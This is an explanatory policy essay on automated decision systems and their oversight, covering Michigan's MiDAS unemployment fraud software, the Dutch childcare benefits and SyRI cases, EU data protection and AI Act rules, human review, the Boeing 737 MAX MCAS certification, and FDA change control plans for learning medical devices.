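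Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency was short of money. In 2010, after the recession, it owed the federal government $3.8 billion, and the state's auditor thought it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024). One of the agency's contractors also saw automation as a way to change the habits of staff, who were reluctant to find fraud because they considered it "too punitive on the claimant", according to the ruling in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2020).

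### From a mismatch to a finding of fraud

MiDAS compared claimants' benefit records with the wages employers reported each quarter. If an employer gave no weekly breakdown, the software divided the quarter's wages equally among its 13 weeks. This method had the same flaw as Robodebt's averaging over a year.

In a hypothetical example, a worker earns $1,300 a week for the first five weeks of a quarter, loses the job, and correctly claims $300 a week in benefits for the other eight. The employer reports $6,500 for the quarter, which MiDAS averages over all 13 weeks to get $500 a week. If earning $500 a week disqualifies someone from any benefit, the worker appears to have wrongly received $2,400.

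The software then sent a questionnaire asking whether the person had intentionally given false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits. One of the listed answers to the second question was "I needed the money". MiDAS treated anyone who chose that answer as having committed fraud, even if they had denied giving false information on purpose. It did the same to people who said somebody else had filed the claim or the regular reports for them.

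MiDAS also found fraud if the person did not reply to its questionnaire within 10 days online or 14 days by post. Many people never saw the questionnaire. MiDAS could look back six years, so it often contacted people who had long since stopped claiming and had no reason to check their online accounts. The emails asked them to log in but did not mention fraud. When the post office returned letters as undeliverable, the software kept sending mail to the same addresses.

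Michigan law defined fraud as an intentional act, so a finding of fraud depended on somebody considering what the claimant had meant to do. MiDAS could not assess intent and treated a claimant's failure to respond as proof of it. In November 2015 the US Department of Labor found that this practice, among others, violated the federal Social Security Act. As in Australia, the conduct was already unlawful when the system began.

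The penalty was twice the overpayment for amounts under $500 and four times for amounts of $500 or more, with interest of 1 per cent a month. The person in the example would owe $12,000. The agency charged Patti Jo Cahoo, who later sued, $7,095 for the alleged overpayment and a $28,380 penalty. A claimant had 30 days to appeal, after which the agency could seize tax refunds and then wages. Carr reports that some people lost their homes or went bankrupt.

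According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), the state fund that received the penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and the legislature took $10 million of it to help balance the budget. This money gave the state a reason not to look closely for mistakes, though it does not prove that anyone designed MiDAS to raise money.

### How often MiDAS was wrong

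The commonly cited 93 per cent error rate for MiDAS is correct but covers only the first cases that the state reviewed. The system had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. By the end of 2016 the state had re-examined 22,427 of them, all decided automatically, and had found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017).

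The final review covered 62,784 cases in which people had not appealed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that a computer had resolved 40,195 of these cases and that reviewers reversed 85 per cent of those findings. The 85 per cent figure is the better one for the automated findings as a whole. If the 40,195 cases include the first batch, reviewers reversed about 74 per cent of the rest.

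Nobody is sure what share of the findings was fully automated. The federal court cites the agency's estimate of about 14.8 per cent, while the final review implies 64 per cent. The two figures are probably based on different definitions of "fully automated", because each case went through several stages and staff could carry out most of them.

A reversal did not always mean that the person owed nothing. The agency said that in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to, but by honest mistake. Staff used to be reluctant to punish such mistakes. In other cases the wages belonged to different weeks, as in the example above.

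### Damages under the state constitution

Grant Bauserman received a demand for $19,910 in December 2014. He appealed on time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015, before deciding his appeal. In September 2015 it accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits, and it later returned the money. By then he had sued on behalf of everyone in his position, arguing that the state had taken their property without due process (fair notice and a chance to be heard).

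The agency replied that claimants could already appeal under the unemployment statute and so could not also sue for damages. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the seven Michigan Supreme Court justices rejected this argument, reasoning that a right nobody can enforce is only a hope. They held that people can sue the state for damages when it violates their rights under the Michigan constitution, unless the constitution gives another branch of government the job of enforcing the right, or another branch already provides a remedy that protects the right at least as well as a lawsuit would. The second exception did not apply because an appeal under the unemployment statute could correct a decision about benefits but could not compensate people for losing their property without a hearing.

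The three dissenters would not have allowed damages. Two of them thought that courts could order the state to stop violating the constitution, but that only the legislature could create a right to money. They also complained that under the majority's test, a remedy would be adequate only if it matched what the judges would have provided. This is a fair criticism of how much power the test gives to judges. But the dissenters' approach would have left Bauserman with a refund, which does little for someone who has already lost a home.

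The court assumed the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so it never decided whether MiDAS was unconstitutional. The state agreed to pay $20 million less than three months later. Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after Bauserman sued. About 3,000 people shared the money, an average of roughly $6,700 each before legal costs. The state had wrongly accused about 40,000 people, but Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) reports that the settlement covered only those who had to pay, or lost tax refunds, without a chance to defend themselves.

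A parallel suit in the federal courts shows why the state ruling mattered. Cahoo and others sued individual officials. Qualified immunity protects such officials unless they broke clearly established law. The trial judge refused to let the plaintiffs sue as a group because MiDAS had treated them in different ways. FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* reproduces the June 2023 appeal ruling, which ended the claims against the last two supervisors. The judges noted that the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and could have appealed months or years before the state took any money, and that no court had clearly condemned such a procedure before. Qualified immunity therefore helps officials most when a system is new. Bauserman avoided this defence by suing the state agency itself.

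### Why small errors ruined Dutch families

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal had two separate causes. One was a harsh interpretation of the law, which did not depend on software. The other was how the tax office chose whom to investigate.

The Dutch government pays parents part of the cost of childcare in advance, and parents pay the rest. For years the tax office, which runs the scheme, held that parents who could not prove they had paid their whole share were entitled to nothing. Suppose a year of childcare costs €10,000 and the benefit covers 80 per cent, so the parents receive €8,000 and owe €2,000, but they have proof of paying only €1,500 of their share. On a proportionate reading, the proven cost is €9,500, the correct benefit is €7,600 and the parents must repay €400, but the tax office would have demanded the full €8,000.

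Parents appealed, but the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted for years that the law required full repayment. In October 2019 it reversed its position and ruled that the tax office could reclaim a proportionate amount, although parliament had not rewritten the relevant provisions. Dutch judges could therefore have stopped the full repayments earlier, whereas Australian tribunals repeatedly rejected their government's calculation but could not stop the scheme.

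Officials generally denied an affordable repayment plan to parents they had labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence. Families who had made a small mistake, or none, faced debts of tens of thousands of euros and had no reasonable way to pay them.

### Nationality and the choice of whom to check

From 2013 the tax office also used a risk model to select benefit applications for checking. The model learned from past applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect, and it kept learning from new results. It gave each new application a score and sent those with the highest scores to staff. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the staff who received these applications were not told why the model had selected each one.

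One of the factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. A model that learns from its own selections can strengthen such a bias. Suppose two groups of 1,000 parents each have errors in 10 per cent of applications. If staff check 200 parents in the first group and 100 in the second, they will find about 20 errors in the first and 10 in the second. An analyst who counts these errors but ignores how many parents were checked will conclude that the first group is twice as risky and direct even more checks to it.

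The Dutch data protection authority reported in July 2020 that the tax office's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The office should have deleted its records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities in 2014, but still held them for 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). Enforcement Tracker, a database of data protection penalties, records that the authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million. The authority found that the office had not needed the nationality information to assess claims, fight organised fraud or classify risks.

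In April 2022 the authority fined the tax office another €3.7 million over a separate blacklist of about 270,000 suspected fraudsters. EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* reports that the office had no legal basis for the list, that much of the information was wrong and that it was poorly protected. Human judgment was no safeguard here, because managers, according to WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022), had told staff to treat people's nationality and appearance as signs of possible fraud.

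Fixing only the biased model or only the strict reading of the law would have left a serious problem. With a fair model, the office would have chosen families more evenly but still ruined them over small errors. Under a proportionate law, it would usually have demanded much less from foreign parents, though the biased model would still have led it to investigate them unfairly. The strict reading probably caused more of the financial harm, and in some of the best-known cases the model played no part. In those cases, a special team suspected particular childcare agencies and stopped payments to their customers as a group.

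### The government's fall and the cost of repair

In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and Mark Rutte's government resigned the following month. His party won the election in March, and he remained prime minister.

In December 2020, a few weeks before it resigned, the government had promised at least €30,000 to every recognised victim. The present government's answers to parliament in Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026) describe the scheme as of last March. It had recognised 43,753 victims by the end of 2025. About 60 per cent of those who had gone through a full assessment received the minimum, and the average payment was about €40,400. The payments totalled just over €1.7 billion. The whole recovery operation, which also includes debt relief and other support, had cost about €6.9 billion, and the data protection authority's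 first fine was about 0.04 per cent of that amount. The government expected the operation's total cost to stay within €11.6 billion.

A flat sum works like a rule, because officials do not have to measure each family's loss. It let the government pay many people before working out exactly what had happened to them. But some people receive more than they lost, and in July 2026 the finance ministry acknowledged in its *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) that press reports of possible overcompensation had raised legitimate questions.

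Individual assessment has been slow and often inaccurate. An initial quick check turned away 14,805 parents whom officials recognised as victims after a full assessment. Judges had set the compensation office 17,937 deadlines for deciding cases, and it had missed 14,083 of them. At the end of 2025, 8,703 objections were still open. By March, about 19,000 parents had asked for compensation for further losses, and the office had dealt with 3,300 of these requests. The government still aimed to finish by the end of 2027, but warned that objections or a rush of complicated claims could cause delays.

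### A system stopped for its secrecy

Dutch judges had meanwhile halted another system, SyRI (System Risk Indication), without proof that it had made mistakes. SyRI let public bodies combine their records on people's work, benefits, taxes, housing and debts to find possible fraud. Software compared the records with a risk model and produced reports on people who seemed worth investigating. The authorities had used it mainly in poorer neighbourhoods.

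Civil rights groups and others challenged the law behind SyRI. The government refused to disclose the model or the factors it used, arguing that cheats would learn how to avoid detection. On 5 February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law breached the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that the state could use new technology against benefit fraud. But they could not check how the model worked or whether it discriminated, and the state usually did not tell people that it had processed their data. The judges concluded that, without such checks and notice, the intrusion was out of proportion to its purpose.

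In Michigan, people had to lose money before they could claim damages. The Dutch court required the government to show that its safeguards were adequate, so the court could intervene earlier. The government did not appeal, but the ruling concerned only SyRI. Parliament has since passed a broader law, which critics call "Super SyRI", on sharing data between agencies.

### Article 22 and scores that people follow

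More generally, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards, so a government can still automate benefit decisions if it passes such a law.

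The word "solely" left an obvious way around the rule. An agency could have an employee approve whatever a software-generated score indicated, then argue that a person had made the decision.

The EU's highest court closed much of this gap in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German company, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A bank refused somebody a loan because of a poor score, and SCHUFA would not explain in detail how it had calculated the score. The company argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the person could get no useful information from either company, since the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing. In February 2025 the same court added, in an Austrian case,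 that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how such a company used their data, and that a complicated formula alone is not enough.

The SCHUFA ruling should cover a benefits office that routinely stops payments when a score is high. It is less clear whether the ruling covers a model that only chooses whom to investigate. An honest claimant may only be asked for receipts, which is much less serious than being refused a loan. But in the Netherlands, an investigation often led to a demand to repay the whole benefit. The SyRI court thought that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life, although it did not decide whether Article 22 applied.

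### The AI Act and public registers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates such systems in advance. It classifies AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. Developers must control the quality of the data, test the system and design it to keep logs. A public body that uses it must first assess its effects on fundamental rights and then have trained people oversee it. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role.

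These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, largely because the technical standards were not ready. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make most older systems comply.

The EU AI Act would probably have covered the Dutch risk model, though an agency could argue that the model chose whom to check and did not assess eligibility. The act might not have covered MiDAS, because it defines AI as software that infers how to produce its outputs and excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. MiDAS followed fixed if-then steps, and Robodebt relied on simple division. Lawmakers reasonably wanted to avoid regulating ordinary software such as spreadsheets, but simple software caused two major benefit scandals. Victims of such a system in Europe would have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR and ordinary administrative law,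 which apply regardless of how complex the software is.

Advance testing can at least stop a bad model before it does much harm. Amsterdam spent years developing a system to choose welfare applications for investigation, and consulted outside experts and benefit recipients. MIT Technology Review and its partners reported in 2025 that an early version wrongly flagged migrants too often. The city adjusted the model, but in a live pilot it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women too often instead. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding errors, and Amsterdam abandoned it in 2023.

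Public registers are a cheaper safeguard. In December 2022 the Dutch government opened a national register of algorithms, in which agencies describe what their systems do, what data they use and their legal basis. Registration was voluntary at first, so an agency could leave out a system it did not want to discuss. Under the AI Act, public authorities will have to register their high-risk systems in an EU database. Entries are more useful when they are specific. Michigan's claimants would have learned very little from an entry that read "The system compares income data to detect overpayments", but a lawyer could have spotted the error in minutes if the entry had said that the system divides quarterly wages by 13.

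### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Michigan's main remedy was to require human review of fraud findings. A January 2017 law required a state worker to verify every finding of fraud (Associated Press, 2017). A second law that December, *Enrolled House Bill No. 5166* (Michigan Legislature, 2017), prohibits findings based "solely on a computer-identified discrepancy" and requires an employee to examine the facts and "independently determine" that the person acted intentionally. Article 22 of the GDPR and the AI Act also rely heavily on human involvement.

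The final review reversed 44 per cent of Michigan's fraud findings even where an investigator had been involved, compared with 85 per cent where the software had decided alone. Investigators may have received a different mix of cases, on which the software alone would also have made fewer mistakes. The federal court also noted that staff could decide cases by following the same if-then steps as the software, and employees who do that will usually repeat its mistakes.

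Staff may also lack the time or confidence to disagree with the software. In 2014, Polish job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change the result, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, they did so in fewer than one in a hundred cases. A safeguard that staff use so rarely is unlikely to catch many errors, though the low rate does not prove that they missed any, since it is unclear how many results were wrong.

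Experimental evidence is more mixed. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested more than 2,800 people in the Netherlands, including 1,345 civil servants, and found that participants did not trust advice from an algorithm more than the same advice from a human expert. In one of the three studies, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because the recent childcare scandal had made them more alert to discrimination, an effect that may fade as people forget the scandal.

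Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI performed worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help when the person was better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. This makes sense because a reviewer who knows less than the software cannot reliably tell when to overrule it.

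The best evidence in favour of human review comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. A model gives each report a risk score, but for a time a technical fault made some scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga and two colleagues (2020) compared the displayed scores with the correct ones and found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's permission to overrule it. The workers did not know about the fault, but they had spoken to the callers and could look up the families' records, so they could judge a report without relying on the score. The Dutch staff who received cases without being told why the model had flagged them were much less able to do this.

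Even good reviewers cannot make a very inaccurate system reliable. Suppose software accuses 1,000 people of fraud and 850 of them are innocent, which matches the 85 per cent error rate in Michigan's final review. If reviewers clear half of the innocent people and none of the guilty, 575 accusations remain, and 425 of them, or 74 per cent, are still false.

In 2022 Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people usually cannot do what the policies expect of them. He warned that a nominal reviewer can make a bad system look acceptable and take the blame when it fails. He proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that its reviewers can catch errors before it relies on those reviewers. These requirements would also slow useful automation, but an agency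 could test its reviewers with fairly little extra work by adding cases with known errors to their ordinary workload.

Michigan's December 2017 law also made two changes that rely less on reviewers being alert. The agency now needs weekly wage records from the employer before it can accuse someone of fraud over unreported earnings. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that, among cases with some staff involvement, 72 per cent of the reversals involved averaged wages. The law also cut the usual penalty for a first offence to the amount overpaid, so a person wrongly found to have committed fraud over $2,400 would now owe $4,800 in repayment and penalty instead of $12,000.

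## Approving products that change: the Boeing 737 MAX and learning medical software

Amsterdam chose to test its fraud model on real cases, and abandoned it when the results were poor. Makers of aircraft and many medical devices must get a regulator's approval before they can sell a new product. Advance approval is one of the strictest kinds of ex ante rule, and in aviation it has a very good record. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel of experts from American agencies and nine foreign regulators, put the five-year worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights.

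An approval covers a product as its maker described it at the time. Boeing changed a control system on the 737 MAX during development, and the safety review did not keep up. Medical software that learns raises a similar problem because it can change after approval, while hospitals are using it.

### How MCAS outgrew its description

Boeing designed the MAX as a new version of the 737, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first approved in 1967. When a manufacturer changes an approved design, it must show that the changed parts, and any parts those changes affect, meet current requirements, but the rest can often meet older ones. This spares manufacturers from proving again that familiar parts are safe, but it also gives them a reason to present each change as small.

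The MAX's larger engines made it handle differently in some steep manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it is too large, the wing stalls, meaning it loses lift. When a sensor showed a large angle of attack, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

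According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, MCAS originally worked only at high speed in conditions that airliners rarely meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. In March 2016, a year before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees per activation.

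A larger movement made aerodynamic sense, because at low speed the tail has to move further to have the same effect. AVweb's *FAA Oversight Of MAX MCAS Changes Questioned* quotes an explanation that the change did not trigger another safety assessment because it did not affect "the most critical phase of flight". That reasoning assumes MCAS activates only when it should, but a faulty sensor could activate it soon after take-off, when the pilots have little height in which to recover.

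Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so the stabiliser would have moved about 1.1 degrees by then, which Boeing thought pilots could handle. The original limit would have stopped each activation at 0.6 degrees, after little more than two seconds, however slowly the pilots reacted, but the new limit allowed it to continue for more than nine seconds.

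The review panel found no studies supporting the FAA's guidance on reaction times. It cited NASA research in which airline pilots took much longer, even when they expected the problem. By July 2015, Boeing had recorded that a response slower than 10 seconds could be "catastrophic", but according to the House committee, it never shared this with the FAA.

The 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation, with no limit on the total. If the pilots used their switches to bring the nose back up, MCAS reset and could activate again. If they undid only 1.5 degrees of each 2.5-degree movement, the stabiliser would end each round one degree further out of position and would reach its physical limit of just under five degrees during the fourth activation.

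The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. The sensors stick out near the nose, where birds and airport equipment can hit them. Bloomberg counted at least 140 cases of such damage on American aircraft since the early 1990s. Boeing had built a safer version of MCAS for an Air Force refuelling tanker. It used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the controls.

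Boeing's engineers had noticed the weakness. In December 2015 one asked whether a single faulty sensor could affect MCAS. In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against him, another asked what would happen if the sensor readings were wrong. A colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down. Participants at a meeting a week later concluded that other systems would also react to the fault and that the fault did not require a redesign.

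### Why the safety review did not follow

The FAA's information about MCAS was incomplete and partly out of date. HeraldNet reports that the original safety document Boeing provided gave the limit as 0.6 degrees. The review panel found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans or its preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed version.

Boeing had played down MCAS from early on. In 2013 its staff planned to treat it as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. One email explained that calling it a new function might mean "greater certification and training impact". Boeing later told the House committee that it had informed the FAA of the wider operating range many times, and that FAA staff had watched the expanded version during test flights.

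This defence is partly true. The panel accepted that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS, but found that separate groups had received the information in fragments, so nobody at the agency could easily see everything the system could do. The certification process produced 88 "issue papers" on features of the MAX, and none was specifically about MCAS.

Pilots knew even less. On the morning that Boeing's managers approved the redesign, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about it.

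Some of Boeing's safety calculations were also doubtful. The company had to show that the probability of a hazardous MCAS failure was no more than one in 10 million. It assumed that the aircraft would be in the relevant flight conditions only a thousandth of the time, so the system itself could pass with a failure probability of one in 10,000. The review panel thought the guidance Boeing had used was meant for choosing test flights and could not support this calculation.

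Boeing's own employees did much of the checking. The FAA, like most aviation regulators, authorises some of a manufacturer's staff to approve work on its behalf. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It at first kept approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but delegated one in December 2016 and the other in January 2017. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, while the Boeing organisation that did the delegated work had about 1,500.

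Delegation gives a regulator expertise it could not afford to employ, and the panel did not consider it unsafe in itself. But the FAA has to know enough about a design to decide which parts to examine itself, and it didn't know enough about MCAS. The panel believed closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. It also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. Boeing wanted the aircraft approved quickly, which made it harder for them to be strict.

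### Two crashes and their investigations

On 28 October 2018 a newly fitted sensor gave false readings on a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser's motor. They landed safely, but the captain did not record this step in the maintenance log. The next day the same aircraft took off with a different crew. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

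The FAA responded with an emergency directive that told pilots how to deal with a runaway stabiliser, and let the MAX keep flying. An FAA analysis that December estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. Another faulty sensor reading had caused MCAS to activate four times. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after every other aviation authority had done so.

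Poor maintenance and gaps in training may have contributed to the crashes, though all four pilots had flown at least 200 hours on 737s. Those failings would matter less in an aircraft that could tolerate a single faulty sensor.

Investigators disagreed about whether Boeing had broken the technical rules. An FAA draft review after the first crash found no "noncompliances", and the House committee concluded that a system in which a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months was fundamentally flawed. The review panel was less sure that the MAX had complied, because MCAS might count as a system for identifying stalls, and its vulnerability to a single failure would then not have met FAA guidance. But the panel agreed that Boeing and the FAA had followed the procedure for changed products. That procedure worked for separate changes but did not require anyone to examine how all of them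 interacted across the whole aircraft and its crew.

Criminal prosecution accomplished less than the inquiries. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, to resolve a charge that it had conspired to deceive the FAA about MCAS. In 2022 a jury acquitted Forkner, the only individual prosecuted. A judge dismissed the case against Boeing in November 2025 at the government's request.

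### How far the aviation reforms have gone

Boeing redesigned MCAS before the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. The new version compares both sensors, according to the FAA findings quoted by the Senate Commerce Committee. It activates only once per event, and pilots can always overpower it.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act the following month. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must check a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions about critical design features. The act also protects employees from interference when they do work the FAA has delegated. These provisions address the main failures fairly directly, though they still rely on the manufacturer to identify which systems are critical.

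Putting the reforms into practice has taken years. Airfreight News' *Watchdog calls FAA oversight still inadequate after reforms* reports that the FAA accepted 14 recommendations from the Transportation Department's inspector general and promised to complete them by 2025. In July of that year, Elias and Tang (2025), analysts at the Congressional Research Service, still listed the required certification changes among the matters the FAA was addressing. The FAA has told Congress that lawmakers extended several of the act's provisions and added annual training for employees who do delegated work.

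Congress softened one requirement. The act barred the FAA from approving new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern alerting system, which helps pilots handle several warnings at once. Two MAX models lacked one and were not ready in time, so Congress exempted them. In return, it required every MAX to have an additional source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence false stall and speed warnings. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, reports that the approval of the last model on 20 October 2026 triggered the new requirements. New aircraft must comply within a year and existing ones within three. The two exempted models will not have the better alerting system, but the new requirements will improve hundreds of aircraft that the original deadline did not cover.

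The FAA has meanwhile returned another kind of authority to Boeing, the authority to make the final check on each finished MAX and 787. The FAA took over these checks for the MAX after the crashes and for the larger 787 in 2022. From September 2025 Boeing and the FAA did the checks in alternate weeks and reached similar findings. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that the FAA let Boeing resume all of them in July 2026. Comparing results first was a sensible test. But these checks establish whether an aircraft matches its approved design, so they could not have caught MCAS, which was part of the design.

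Other evidence on supervision is less reassuring. In January 2024 a production fault caused a panel to blow off a MAX in flight, and that October the DOT Office of Inspector General (2024) made 16 recommendations for better oversight of Boeing's factories. Also in 2024, after more than 250 interviews, an expert panel set up under the 2020 act found a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other staff over safety culture, according to AirInsight's *FAA Administrator's report on Boeing*. The panel also thought that employees doing delegated work were better protected from retaliation than before but still vulnerable to it. The FAA remains short of inspectors, according to Bloomberg Government's *FAA Inspector Shortage Threatens Air Safety, Watchdog Warns* (2026).

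A similar dispute later arose over the MAX's engines. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* reports that an FAA board had not addressed all of its own investigators' concerns about a device in the engine. The inspector general urged the agency to notify pilots of the risks.

### Why freezing a medical model does not keep it safe

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including software that reads scans or warns that a patient is getting worse. For most devices that need its review, the company must show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the company later makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it must apply again.

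This rule suits a device that changes every few years. But suppose a company can improve its model every month with new data, and each review takes five months. The company would have to file twelve applications a year, and hospitals would always be using a version at least five months old. Most companies would freeze the model instead. A company could also decide that each update is too minor to need review. It initially makes that judgment itself and records its reasons, but like Boeing with MCAS, it has a commercial reason to call a change small.

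A frozen model can still become less reliable as patients, equipment and medical practice change, which doctors call performance drift. For example, software might detect 90 per cent of patients with a disease and wrongly flag 10 per cent of those without it. If 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, the software produces 90 correct alerts and 90 false ones. If the hospital starts testing healthier people and only 20 in 1,000 have the disease, the same software produces 18 correct alerts and 98 false ones. The share of alerts that are correct falls from 50 to 16 per cent.

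Sharon Davis and colleagues (2017) measured drift in seven models that predicted kidney injury in patients at American veterans' hospitals. They built the models from admissions in 2003 and tested them on admissions from the next nine years. The models remained good at ranking patients by risk, but the risks they predicted were increasingly too high. Doctors could still have used them to compare patients, but treating everybody above a fixed predicted risk would have meant treating too many people.

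Drift can also be sudden. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used sepsis warning tool because the pandemic had changed its patients and the tool was producing too many false alerts. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) found that across 24 hospitals the tool's daily alerts rose by 43 per cent in the early weeks of the pandemic, while patient numbers fell by 35 per cent. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, since Covid-19 made many patients very ill.

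The FDA had not reviewed that sepsis tool, and there is less evidence about drift in devices it has cleared. Hospitals often learn the correct diagnosis late or not at all, and the FDA's system for reporting device problems is designed for malfunctions and injuries, so a gradual loss of accuracy can go unreported. A 2025 study of 950 AI devices linked 60 of them to 182 recalls, about 43 per cent of which came within a year of clearance. Such early recalls suggest that many of the problems were present from the start. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how best to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use, which suggests it did not yet have a settled method.

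### Stating the changes in advance

The FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan. When a company first applies for approval, it describes the updates it expects to make. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those updates without applying again.

The agency proposed the idea in a discussion paper in April 2019. It noted that the AI devices it had approved were typically "locked", meaning that the same input always gave the same result. It warned that it might need new powers from Congress to carry out the proposal fully. In February 2020 it nevertheless authorised a device with such a plan. The device is a program that guides people through taking ultrasound images of the heart.

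Congress supplied the legal authority in December 2022 with a statute that lets companies make changes that follow an approved plan without a new application, as long as the device remains safe and effective. The statute also guards against gradual drift from one product to the next. A company seeking approval for a new device by showing that it is equivalent to an older one must compare it with the version the FDA originally reviewed, not one updated under a plan.

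The FDA then published detailed guidance on predetermined change control plans, first as a draft in April 2023 and then in final form in December 2024 (King & Spalding, *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*, 2024). The final version stayed close to the draft but covered all AI software instead of only machine learning (Baumhardt, *Small Change*, 2025). The FDA issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

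Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* sets out the three parts of a plan. First, the company lists the changes it intends to make. Second, it explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, including what data it will use and what results a new version must achieve. Third, it assesses their benefits and risks and says how it will control the risks.

The FDA's 2019 paper gave the example of software that monitors patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. Suppose, with invented figures, that the approved version detects 90 per cent of unstable patients and gives false alarms for 20 per cent of stable ones. The plan allows the company to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided it still detects at least 90 per cent of unstable patients in records not used to train it.

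If a retrained version detects 91 per cent of unstable patients and gives false alarms for 12 per cent, the company can release it. If another version cuts false alarms to 8 per cent but detects only 86 per cent of unstable patients, the company cannot release it under the plan. The FDA did not approve that trade-off, even though some nurses might prefer fewer false alarms. The company would also need a new application to claim that the software could predict instability 15 minutes ahead, however accurate the prediction. Doctors would use a forecast differently from an alarm, and the FDA has not reviewed that use.

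The size of the test matters as much as the target. If the records include only 200 unstable patients, a version with a true detection rate of 88 per cent will reach the 90 per cent target by luck about one time in five. A company that kept retraining and testing until a version passed would probably release one worse than the original. A good plan therefore fixes the number of patients and limits repeated attempts. It also compares each version with the one the FDA approved, to keep small changes from accumulating, a risk ESMA warned about in trading.

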